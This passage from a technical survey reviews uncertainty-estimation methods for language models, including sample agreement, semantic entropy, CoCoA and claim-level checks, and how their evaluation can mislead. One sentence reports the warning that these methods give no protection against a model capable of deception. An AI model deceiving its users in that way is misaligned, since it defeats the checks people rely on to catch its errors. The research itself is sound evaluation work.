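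It did for all three statements on all eight datasets. Sim-Correct had the largest differences, which is unsurprising because answers that match the same reference are bound to resemble one another. The effects were weaker for summaries, where good answers can differ widely. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the difference for Sim-Any was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The hypothesis can hold on average but fail for individual questions, so Xiao and colleagues divided the questions into groups and ran a significance test on each group. On Natural Questions, the pass rate reached 60% only when groups contained five or six questions. Some failures are unavoidable, because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong provides nothing to compare. The test also treats pairs of answers as independent, although each answer appears in 29 pairs, so the true pass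 rate may be lower.

Mixing temperatures probably exaggerated the effect. At a temperature of 1.5, a model produces more garbled text, which is more likely to be wrong and less like the other samples. The gap between correct and incorrect answers was larger with mixed temperatures than with a fixed 0.25. For question answering, the researchers also used word overlap both to compare the samples and to grade them against the reference answer, which may have created some of the association. That can't explain the SQL results, because they ran each query on the database and checked its output.

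An answer's average similarity to the others, used as a confidence score, reached an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on the SQL dataset Spider. Geometric and harmonic means, which a few low similarities pull down further, gave 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76. In the same comparison, eccentricity scored 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31, far below chance. Reversing the ranking would turn these into 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, so the experiment most likely used high eccentricity as a sign of confidence rather than uncertainty, and the low results shouldn't count against eccentricity as a score.

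### Temperature, sample size and cost

Temperature changes how often samples disagree, so users have to choose the threshold at the temperature they will use. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, two samples differ 32% of the time. They differ 11% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 44% at temperature 2.

A small sample also adds noise to the score. If a model answers Canberra with 60% probability, five draws will contain exactly three Canberras only 35% of the time, so most repeats of the Australian experiment would give a different score.

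Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, measured how much drawing more samples helps. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew between 2 and 16 more answers at temperature 0.5, excluding unlikely tokens. GPT-4.1 judged whether the original answer was correct. The table gives the AUROC for two of the seven models they tested, each on a different set of questions.

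| Model and questions | Score | 2 extra samples | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Degree | 0.793 | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Eigenvalue | 0.802 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Eccentricity | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Natural Questions | Degree | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Natural Questions | Eigenvalue | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.753 | 0.751 |
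| Gemma 3 12B, Natural Questions | Eccentricity | 0.665 | 0.697 | 0.741 | 0.756 |

For Qwen, going from two extra samples to eight improved all three scores by about 0.06, but the next eight added only about 0.01. For Gemma, the degree score was nearly at its best with two extra samples, and the eigenvalue score got slightly worse with more. Eight extra samples look like a sensible limit for short factual answers, and sometimes two are enough.

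Cao and colleagues also propose a method that groups the answers by meaning, offers the groups to the model as a multiple-choice question, and uses the probability of the original answer's letter as the score. With two extra samples, it reached 0.933 for Qwen on TriviaQA, well above any agreement score with sixteen. But asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.890 without any extra samples. Most of the method's performance seems to come from the model's assessment of its own answer, so the result doesn't show that two samples are enough to measure agreement. Reading that assessment requires token probabilities.

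Another way to get more from a small number of samples is to avoid drawing the same answer twice. When Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from a small Gemma model, 30–50% of the short answers repeated one already drawn. They propose using *beam search* instead, which keeps the M most probable partial answers at every step and returns M different strings. Each string then counts in proportion to its probability. If beam search returned the four strings in the Australia example, the two wordings of Canberra would have 0.45 of the total probability of 0.85, so the answer-level uncertainty of Canberra would be 0.47, rather than the 0.40 that came from five random draws.

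Beam search gives the same result on every run, but it leaves out every string it doesn't return. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that beam search has a smaller expected squared error than sampling whenever the M returned strings cover more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability. For ten strings the threshold is 84%, which about 23% of the TriviaQA questions reached. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report improvements over sampling across six sets of questions. However, beam search needs access to token probabilities.

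Mistakes by the comparison model can raise or lower the score. If it failed to match "It is Canberra" with "Canberra", the degree score in the Australian example would rise from 0.56 to 0.72. If it judged Sydney and Melbourne to mean the same, the score would fall to 0.48. A standard entailment model may be good enough for short answers. Cao and colleagues tried two larger ones in place of theirs, and the AUROC of their method changed by at most 0.007. Varying the sampling temperature from 0.25 to 1 changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. Since their method also relies on the language model's self-assessment, a score based only on agreement could be more sensitive to both changes.

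Comparing every pair of M samples in both directions requires M(M − 1) judgements from the entailment model, or 20 for five samples and 90 for ten. An answer-level score that compares only the displayed answer with M extra samples requires 2M. For short answers, generating the samples takes most of the computation, because entailment models are small compared with the language model. Generating a response with eight extra samples takes about nine times as much computation as generating the response alone, though the software can generate the samples in parallel.

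### Long answers and consistent inventions

Two long answers usually agree on some points and differ on others. Two biographies may give the same profession and birthplace but different dates of birth, and a single similarity score for the pair wouldn't show which statement to doubt. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, therefore scores each sentence separately. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and gives each sentence of the original a higher uncertainty score the less the new responses support it. Bouchard and Chauhan list three of the ways it makes this comparison: statistics of word sequences, embeddings of individual words, and multiple-choice questions generated from the text.

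Later methods split sentences into single claims. "She was born in Dublin in 1950" contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true. A claim's score is usually the share of sampled responses that support it.

In long answers, support from other samples is weaker evidence that a claim is true, because each sentence depends on what the model has already written. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the biography were false. Yet three of the five sampled responses supported the claim that he was an architect, because once a response calls him one, the rest of it has to fit. When asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

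Their method, *interrogative uncertainty quantification*, uses such separate questions systematically:

1. Sample five long responses at temperature 1 and have the same model break each one into claims.
2. For each claim, record the share of responses that support it.
3. Have the model write up to three short questions about the claim, and answer each several times without seeing the original response.
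4. Have the model estimate how far these answers contradict the claim and those before it, from 0% to 100%. *Faithfulness* is 1 minus the average contradiction.
5. Combine support with faithfulness. Low faithfulness in one claim also lowers confidence in the claims that follow, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

The architect claim had a support score of 0.60 but a faithfulness score of only 0.17. Faithfulness was this low partly because the model mistakenly rated the answer "architect" as a 50% contradiction of "Irish architect". With a rating of zero, faithfulness would have been 0.33. Asking separate questions also failed to expose an invented award. The model named other awards when asked, but a person can win several, so the answers barely contradicted the claim. Its faithfulness was 0.72, which made the support score of 0.20 the better warning.

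The printed formula for the last step defines uncertainty as support multiplied by unfaithfulness, which would make a claim more uncertain as more samples supported it. This is probably a misprint, because support counts as evidence of truth in the worked example.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 general topics, using GPT-4o to check each claim against Wikipedia. Their method detected false claims only slightly better than a simple count of the responses supporting each claim. Its average AUROC was 0.864 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for the count alone, and 0.740 on general topics, compared with 0.723.

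One experiment tested whether earlier claims lead the model to invent later ones. The researchers compared the separate answers with the claims that came after the one in question, instead of those up to and including it. If inventions follow from what the model has already written, this comparison should work less well. The average AUROC on biographies fell to 0.846, erasing a little over half of the gain. The order of the claims evidently matters, but some of the improvement seems to come simply from asking more questions.

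The procedure takes a lot of computation. GPT-4o extracted 9,035 claims from 485 responses, wrote 20,387 questions and gave 61,161 answers, or about 126 answers per response. Writing a single response took 262 tokens on average, including the prompt, whereas the whole procedure took about 254,000 tokens per topic, for five responses. More than half of those tokens were used to check which responses supported which claims, a step that simpler methods also need. Fan and colleagues report that the procedure uses 47% more tokens than one such method, but their baseline includes the tokens they used to check claims against Wikipedia. Someone using the method wouldn't need that step, and without it the increase is 81%.

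### Sampling answers along a reasoning chain

With a chain of thought, sampling can also show how the model's uncertainty changes as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had a model write one solution to a maths problem, then cut the solution off after each step and had the model complete it five times at temperature 0.7. The final answers were numbers, so exact match was enough to compare them. The uncertainty after each step is the entropy of the five answers, with each distinct answer's share as its probability. Five identical answers give 0 nats, a split of three, one and one gives 0.95, and five different answers give 1.61. Zhao calls a chain *monotone* if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

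In a pilot on 300 problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 68.8% right when its chain was monotone and 46.8% when it wasn't. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had no detectable relation to correctness. A large fall doesn't necessarily mean the answer is right, because a chain can settle quickly on a wrong one.

The pilot's estimate of the effect size is unreliable. The model scored 63% overall in the pilot but about 90% on the full set of 1,319 problems, a difference far too large to be chance. The conditions must have differed, or the software misread answers in the pilot. In three further runs of 300 problems with other random seeds, the accuracy gap between monotone and other chains averaged 9.1 percentage points, compared with 21.9 in the pilot. On the full set it was 11.5 points (93.2% against 81.7%).

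The gap was larger on MATH500, where monotone chains were right 63.7% of the time and the others 30.4%, but only 27% of chains were monotone. Counting the rises gave a finer ranking, with accuracy falling from 63.7% for chains with no rises to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

Zhao reports that the pilot result doesn't change for any tolerance up to 0.10, but this check is weak. Five answers can produce only seven different entropy values, and the closest two are 0.105 apart, so a tolerance smaller than that makes no difference. A single stray answer among the five, however, can raise the entropy from 0 to 0.50 and break the pattern.

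Chain length could again explain the result, since a longer chain has more opportunities for a rise. In the pilot, 81% of chains with up to three steps were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. After Zhao removed the effect of length, monotonicity still correlated weakly with correctness (0.18). At 73.7% coverage, accuracy was 68.8% when keeping the monotone chains and 65.6% when keeping the shortest ones. Averaged over all coverage levels, however, ranking by length did just as well.

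The method used about 1,500 tokens per problem, and Zhao presents it as an alternative to sampling dozens of complete solutions that takes less compute. But three complete solutions were enough to match it. They took 831 tokens, little more than half as many, and keeping the problems on which they agreed most gave an accuracy of 70.6% at the same coverage, which is only about four more correct answers out of 221.

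## Scores that combine probability and agreement

Exact match is enough to compute the entropy of numerical answers, but not of free-text answers. *Semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised it the following year.

### Semantic entropy step by step

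The revised method has four steps:

1. Sample M answers to the question, and record their probabilities if the model provides them.
2. Take each answer in turn and use an entailment model to compare it with the first member of every group so far. If each of the two implies the other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each group, then divide by the total for all the groups, so that the shares sum to one.
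4. Compute the entropy of the shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

The entailment model receives the question along with each answer, because a single word like "Canberra" isn't a statement and can't imply anything by itself. As answers to a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" imply each other. Comparing each answer with only one member per group saves time, but it assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. An entailment model's outputs don't always follow that rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

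In the Australia example, the groups are Canberra (in two wordings), Sydney and Melbourne. The strings in each group have total probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing these by their sum, 0.85, gives shares of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, and the semantic entropy is 0.96 nats.

*Discrete* semantic entropy, the version that only counts samples, is a consistency score. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give an entropy of 0.95 nats. Without grouping, the four strings would have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.33 nats. The extra 0.38 nats come only from the two ways of writing Canberra.

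Farquhar and colleagues also correct for length by replacing each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. That gives 0.63 for "Canberra" and 0.47 for "It is Canberra", a total of about 1.1 for one meaning. Because a probability can't exceed one, the third step has to rescale the totals. With this correction, the entropy in the example is 0.97 nats. Farquhar and colleagues note that the correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

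The formula in the 2023 paper instead averaged −log P over the groups, giving each group the same weight. In the paper's own example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" have a combined probability of 0.9 and "London" has 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.33 nats. Once both meanings appear among the samples, the 2023 formula gives 1.20 nats, because the unlikely "London" counts as much as "Paris". Kuhn and colleagues call their formula an unbiased estimate of the entropy. An average over samples would be unbiased, given the exact probability of each meaning, but an average over distinct meanings is biased. If their software followed the printed formula, the two papers tested somewhat different scores.

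### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, which gives the model a passage to read, and TriviaQA, which makes it rely on memory. They sampled ten answers per question and leniently counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) exceeded 0.3. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Its advantage over entropy computed without grouping the answers grew with model size and the number of samples.

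Much of this performance came from grouping answers by meaning alone. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, only 0.04 below semantic entropy. On CoQA, the count's AUROC was just 0.66. There was little variation to count because the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, and even for those it got wrong, the samples had only 1.77 distinct meanings on average.

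To check the grouping step, the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand. Their entailment model, a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. They got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate.

The 2024 experiments used chat and instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary maths, with 400 test questions per set and no passages to read. The models replied in one sentence. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues graded one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and computed the entropy from ten others sampled at temperature 1. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Averaged over all 30 combinations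 of models and question sets, the results were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the strings, without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The gain of 0.10 over ungrouped entropy is the clearest evidence for grouping, since the two scores differ mainly in whether they account for meaning. Semantic entropy was also stable, averaging 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes.

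A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, in this case to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A probe can in principle detect mistakes the model makes consistently, which semantic entropy can't. Farquhar and colleagues take the probe's lower AUROC as a sign that confabulations are a main category of error. But they trained it on only 400 labelled questions per set, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size. Cao and colleagues later reported strong self-assessment results for Qwen2.5-32B, which suggests that P(True) scored low here because of the models of the time.

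Farquhar and colleagues extracted single claims from biographies written by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the discrete semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this score had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Once 20% or more of the claims were rejected, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the remaining claims.

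Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method gives no protection against a model capable of deception. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not cover systematic failures of reasoning or the learned misconceptions already mentioned. In each case the model may give the same wrong answer every time, which makes the entropy zero.

### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high because a question has more than one valid answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a question that asks what it's called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers, so a model that has learned both may divide its probability between them. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on questions that a classifier rated as unambiguous, but it was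 similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA, a common test set, at about 16%.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes the 2023 paper for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding. It derives the score from the theory of uncertainty in classifiers, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. This label seems odd for a score meant to detect missing knowledge. It probably follows a convention that defines aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of one model's distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between several models that would all fit the training data. Kuhn and colleagues didn't try to measure epistemic uncertainty separately because this is difficult and takes a lot of computation with very large models.

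### SentenceSAR and the general form

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others gave it as 1 October 1998. The exact date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the answers fell into two groups and the score wrongly flagged a correct answer.

*SentenceSAR*, which Duan and colleagues proposed alongside TokenSAR, uses degrees of similarity instead of groups. Each sample's probability gets a boost from the other samples, in proportion to how similar they are to it. Vashurin and colleagues show that semantic entropy and SentenceSAR are both special cases of one formula:

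score = (1/M) × Σᵢ h(Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of sample j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of samples i and j, and h turns a probability into an uncertainty, usually by taking the negative logarithm. The inner sum estimates the probability of sample i's meaning, and the outer sum averages over all samples. The formula gives a form of semantic entropy if every similarity is 1 or 0, and SentenceSAR if similarities can take any value in between.

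Suppose three samples each have a probability of one third, and one gives the year while the other two give the exact date. If the year and the exact date are treated as separate groups, the inner sums are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the score is 0.64 nats. If they instead have a similarity of 0.8, the sums rise to 0.87, 0.93 and 0.93, and the score falls to 0.09 nats. Lowering the score in this way is harmful if the similarity model rates two contradictory answers as highly similar.

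The full method, SAR, applies TokenSAR's weights within each sample and then adjusts the result by similarity between samples.

### Why averaging can do worse than perplexity

When Vashurin and colleagues scored the most probable of several samples, perplexity beat semantic entropy and SAR for every model and type of task, even though those two methods use far more information. The researchers attribute this to the two sums in the formula.

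The inner sum doesn't fully remove the effect of wording, because a group's total depends on which wordings the software happened to draw. If "It is Canberra" had been the only wording drawn for Canberra, its total would have been 0.05 instead of 0.45, and Canberra would have looked less likely than Melbourne.

The outer sum averages over answers the user never sees, so the result is a score for the whole question and may be a poor guide to whether the displayed answer is correct.

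When a system shows its most probable answer, the way the remaining probability is spread over other answers may not matter for detecting errors. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on one answer. If the other 40% goes to a single alternative, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats. If it is split evenly among four alternatives, the entropy is 1.23 nats. If the model is well calibrated, its most probable answer is right 60% of the time in both cases, so a filter should treat them alike, but semantic entropy ranks the second as much more doubtful. Chatbots are often poorly calibrated, so the spread could still help to detect errors.

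A question-level score is better suited to decisions about the question, such as whether to search for documents before answering. Judging a particular answer, or choosing between two, requires an answer-level score.

### CoCoA: scoring the answer shown

CoCoA, the method that Vashurin and colleagues propose, leaves the probabilities of the other samples out of the calculation. It multiplies an uncertainty score for the displayed answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples:

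CoCoA = u(answer) × (1/M) × Σᵢ [1 − s(answer, sample i)]

The first factor, u, can be sequence probability, perplexity or mean token entropy. The second is the answer-level consistency score from one row of the similarity table.

| Answer shown | Mean dissimilarity | CoCoA with sequence probability | CoCoA with perplexity | Semantic entropy (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.92 × 0.40 = 0.37 | 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.18 | 0.95 |
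| It is Canberra | 0.40 | 3.00 × 0.40 = 1.20 | 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Sydney | 0.80 | 1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Melbourne | 0.80 | 2.30 × 0.80 = 1.84 | 1.15 × 0.80 = 0.92 | 0.95 |

With sequence probability, CoCoA widens the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney", but "It is Canberra" still scores as more doubtful than "Sydney" because its agreement with the other samples doesn't make up for the low probability of the longer wording. With perplexity, both right answers score as less doubtful than both wrong ones.

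Multiplication loses information when either factor is near zero. If every sample matches the answer exactly, the second factor is zero and so is the product, whether the answer had a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. This is most likely with short answers, where Fadeeva and colleagues found many duplicates. The product also falls to nearly zero when the token probabilities are close to 1, even if the samples disagree.

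### The argument from minimum Bayes risk

The final version of the paper justifies CoCoA through *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule for choosing an output. For each possible answer, one imagines that the truth is a random draw from the model's own distribution, and works out the expected loss from giving that answer:

risk(answer) = expected value of loss(answer, y), where y is a random draw from the model

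The rule is to choose the answer with the lowest risk. Vashurin and colleagues use the risk of the answer shown as a measure of its uncertainty. Different loss functions give different scores.

If the loss is 0 for an identical string and 1 for any other, the risk is 1 − p(answer), or 0.60 for "Canberra". This risk ranks answers in the same order as sequence probability. If the loss is 1 minus the similarity, the risk is the answer's expected dissimilarity to a random draw, estimated at 0.40 from the five samples. Both factors in CoCoA can therefore be derived from the same principle, although the method normally uses −log p instead of 1 − p.

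Minimum Bayes risk gives less support for multiplying probability and agreement. The product is also a risk, under a loss that penalises each disagreement more if the model gave the answer a low probability, but nothing in the theory favours that loss over others. An early version of the paper described the multiplication as heuristic, and the final version makes no formal theoretical claims, so the support for multiplying comes from experiments. Minimum Bayes risk also treats the model's own beliefs as the standard of truth. If a model puts almost all its probability on Sydney, the risk of answering Sydney is low even if that answer is wrong.

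### Which parts of CoCoA matter

Vashurin and colleagues, again using their three base models, changed one part of the method at a time:

- *Adding the two factors* worked less well than multiplying them. The difference in scale may be one reason. Dissimilarity can't exceed 1, but the negative log probability of a long answer can be 10 or more, so it dominates the sum.
- *Averaging dissimilarity over all pairs of samples*, instead of comparing them with the displayed answer, also gave weaker results. This is fairly direct evidence for an answer-level score, since the rest of the method stayed the same.
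- *Using probabilities instead of their logarithms* made little difference.

The choice of similarity measure mattered more. By default, CoCoA uses a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads two texts together and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. The alternatives were an entailment model, word overlap (ROUGE-L) and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text is factually consistent with another. The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, with sequence probability as the first factor and the most probable token chosen at every step.

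| Similarity measure | CoQA | TriviaQA | German–English translation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.350 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Entailment model | 0.364 | 0.606 | 0.467 | 0.344 |
| Word overlap | 0.321 | 0.563 | 0.545 | 0.336 |
| AlignScore | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.452 | 0.367 |

An entailment model is as good as the cross-encoder or slightly better for factual questions, but much worse for translation, perhaps because most translations of a sentence roughly imply one another and differ mainly in quality. Sequence probability alone reached 0.456. The extra samples added 0.127 to this when CoCoA used the cross-encoder, but nothing when it used AlignScore. It makes sense to test several similarity measures before using CoCoA for a new task.

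Some tasks may not suit any general measure of similarity. Vashurin and colleagues mention creative writing, where good outputs ought to differ, and precise reasoning, where two solutions can look almost identical even though a small error makes one of them wrong.

CoCoA still has to generate several samples for every question. A variant called CoCoA Light avoids this by using a small network to predict the dissimilarity factor from activations in the model's middle layers, so the system generates only the answer it shows. With sequence probability as the first factor, CoCoA Light's PRR stayed within about 0.02 of the full method's for all three models on questions, translation and summaries. Training the network requires a set of sampled answers, and using it requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

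## Which scores detect errors best, and how the tests mislead

To compare uncertainty scores, researchers need answers marked right or wrong. AUROC and PRR are both calculated as if these marks were correct. A large test can involve tens of thousands of answers, so a program usually marks them, and its mistakes can determine which score ranks highest.

### When the marks are wrong

Many tests grade an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer, then by the number in the reference, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", the fractions are 1/7 and 1, and the score is 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues counted answers as correct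 if they scored above 0.3, so their rule would mark this correct answer wrong. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings", the wrong answer "the Battle of Bosworth" scores 0.75 and would be marked correct.

If marking errors have no connection with the score under test, they do limited harm. AUROC compares an answer marked wrong with one marked right. If exactly one of the two marks is mistaken, both answers are really of the same kind, and the comparison is a coin toss. If both marks are mistaken, the pair is the wrong way round. Let p be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and q the share marked right that really are right. Then

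measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are false, and the program mismarks a random tenth of the false answers and a random tenth of the true ones. It marks 260 answers wrong, 180 of them correctly, and 740 right, 720 of them correctly, so p + q − 1 is 0.67. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.70, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.63. Both values move a third of the way towards 0.5, and the better score still has the higher AUROC.

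The ranking of scores can change when grading errors and a score share a cause, such as length. Suppose a model gives 800 true answers and 200 false ones, and half of each group is long. The grading program marks half of the long true answers wrong and grades the rest correctly. It therefore marks 400 answers wrong, 300 of them long, and 600 right, 200 of them long. Flagging every long answer gets an AUROC of 0.71, although it would get 0.50 with correct grading. A score that is unrelated to length and would get 0.70 with correct grading drops to 0.60, below the score based only on length.

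Agnimo and colleagues point to two studies of this problem. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that an answer's length can bias both its uncertainty score and its mark, and that simply counting length can then perform about as well as scores designed to measure uncertainty. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (2025) that the ranking of the scores changed substantially depending on whether answers were marked using word overlap, a trained similarity model or a language model. They propose averaging over several judges.

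Vashurin and colleagues rated the same translations with two models that estimate translation quality, COMET and MetricX. The table gives the PRR for German-to-English translation by Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Corrects for length? | PRR with COMET | PRR with MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No | 0.456 | 0.274 |
| Entropy of the strings | No | 0.354 | 0.181 |
| Semantic entropy (no length correction) | No | 0.389 | 0.235 |
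| Perplexity | Yes | 0.422 | 0.388 |
| Mean token entropy | Yes | 0.408 | 0.388 |
| Entropy of the strings, per token | Yes | 0.415 | 0.361 |

The translations and the uncertainty scores are the same in both columns. Switching from COMET to MetricX to rate the translations lowered the performance of scores without a length correction by 0.15 to 0.18, and that of the others by only 0.02 to 0.05. Length is probably the reason, though we can't tell from these numbers whether COMET rates long translations too low or MetricX rates them too high. For this model, dividing sequence probability by length appears to make it slightly worse under COMET but clearly better under MetricX.

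For questions, the second judge was GPT-4o, which replaced AlignScore on the free-text sets. The results changed less, but on TriviaQA the result for sequence probability with Llama rose from 0.526 to 0.564 while semantic entropy stayed at about 0.55, which swapped their order. Because AlignScore is also a trained model, this was a milder change than replacing word overlap would have been.

Agnimo and colleagues also replaced the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with a Qwen model. The two judges largely agreed on short answers. Qwen flagged fewer hallucinations in long answers, but the comparison between scores stayed the same because both judges ranked the answers similarly by quality.

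If the definition of an error depends on an answer's length, a test can mislead even with a perfect judge. For long articles, Agnimo and colleagues used a measure called F1@32, which combines the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports with the number of supported claims divided by 32. They counted anything below 0.5 as an error. An article with ten claims, all true, gets 1 on the first part and 0.31 on the second, for a combined 0.48, so it counts as an error. An uncertainty score can therefore do well on this task partly by detecting answers that say too little.

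### Which answer the system shows

Vashurin and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which of several sampled answers to show, and the best uncertainty score depended on the rule. These are average PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B over four question sets.

| Answer shown | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 0.409 | 0.381 | 0.406 |
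| Most probable of several samples | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.422 |
| Sample that agrees best with the others | 0.415 | 0.408 | 0.478 |

Perplexity's large lead in the second row comes entirely from GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, where it scored 0.911 and the degree score 0.396. On the other three sets the degree score was slightly ahead, at 0.431 against 0.406. The most probable sample on GSM8K was right only 26% of the time, probably because choosing the most probable sample favours short solutions that leave out the working. If so, perplexity was mostly separating solutions with working from those without, which is much easier than finding an arithmetic slip.

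Falcon 3 gave an even more extreme result on GSM8K, where perplexity had a PRR of 1.000 and sequence probability had −0.175. The perfect figure is less impressive than it looks, because Vashurin and colleagues measure the PRR over only the first half of rejections. A score therefore gets 1 if it puts every right answer in the less doubtful half. Only about 21% of the answers were right, so they could easily all fit there.

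When the system instead showed the sample that agreed best with the others, sequence probability became much less useful for factual questions. On TriviaQA, its PRR for Llama fell to 0.247, from 0.526 when the model took the most probable token each time. The degree score's PRR fell only slightly, from 0.622 to 0.611. An answer chosen for its meaning may have an unlikely wording, which lowers its sequence probability.

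### Differences between tasks

Averages over several question sets also hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B when it picks the most probable token at every step. "Agreement" is the average dissimilarity between the displayed answer and the samples, which is the second factor in CoCoA.

| Task | Sequence probability | Degree score | Agreement | Semantic entropy | CoCoA |
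|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.272 | 0.349 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.526 | 0.622 | 0.614 | 0.549 | 0.597 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.508 | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.229 | 0.485 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.368 | 0.375 | 0.372 |
| French–English translation | 0.342 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.297 | 0.456 |
| German–English translation | 0.456 | 0.355 | 0.453 | 0.389 | 0.582 |
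| News summaries (XSum) | 0.328 | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.378 |

For this model, agreement between samples works better than token probabilities on factual questions with free-text answers, but worse on multiple choice and summaries. CoCoA, here with sequence probability as its first factor, is the best score for translation and summaries and is never far behind the best on other tasks.

Repeated sampling adds little on multiple-choice questions. An answer such as "B" has only one usual wording, so the model's probability for that token already measures its confidence in the answer. Random samples give a rougher estimate of the same probability.

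Poor samples also seem to matter. These are base models sampled at temperature 1, and their random answers can be much worse than the answer on display. For Llama, accuracy on MMLU fell from 57% with the most probable token to 37% with a random sample. Agreement with bad samples is weak evidence that the displayed answer is right. The figures for the three models fit this explanation:

| Model | Loss of MMLU accuracy from random sampling | Lead of sequence probability over the degree score (PRR) |
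|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.077 | 0.059 |

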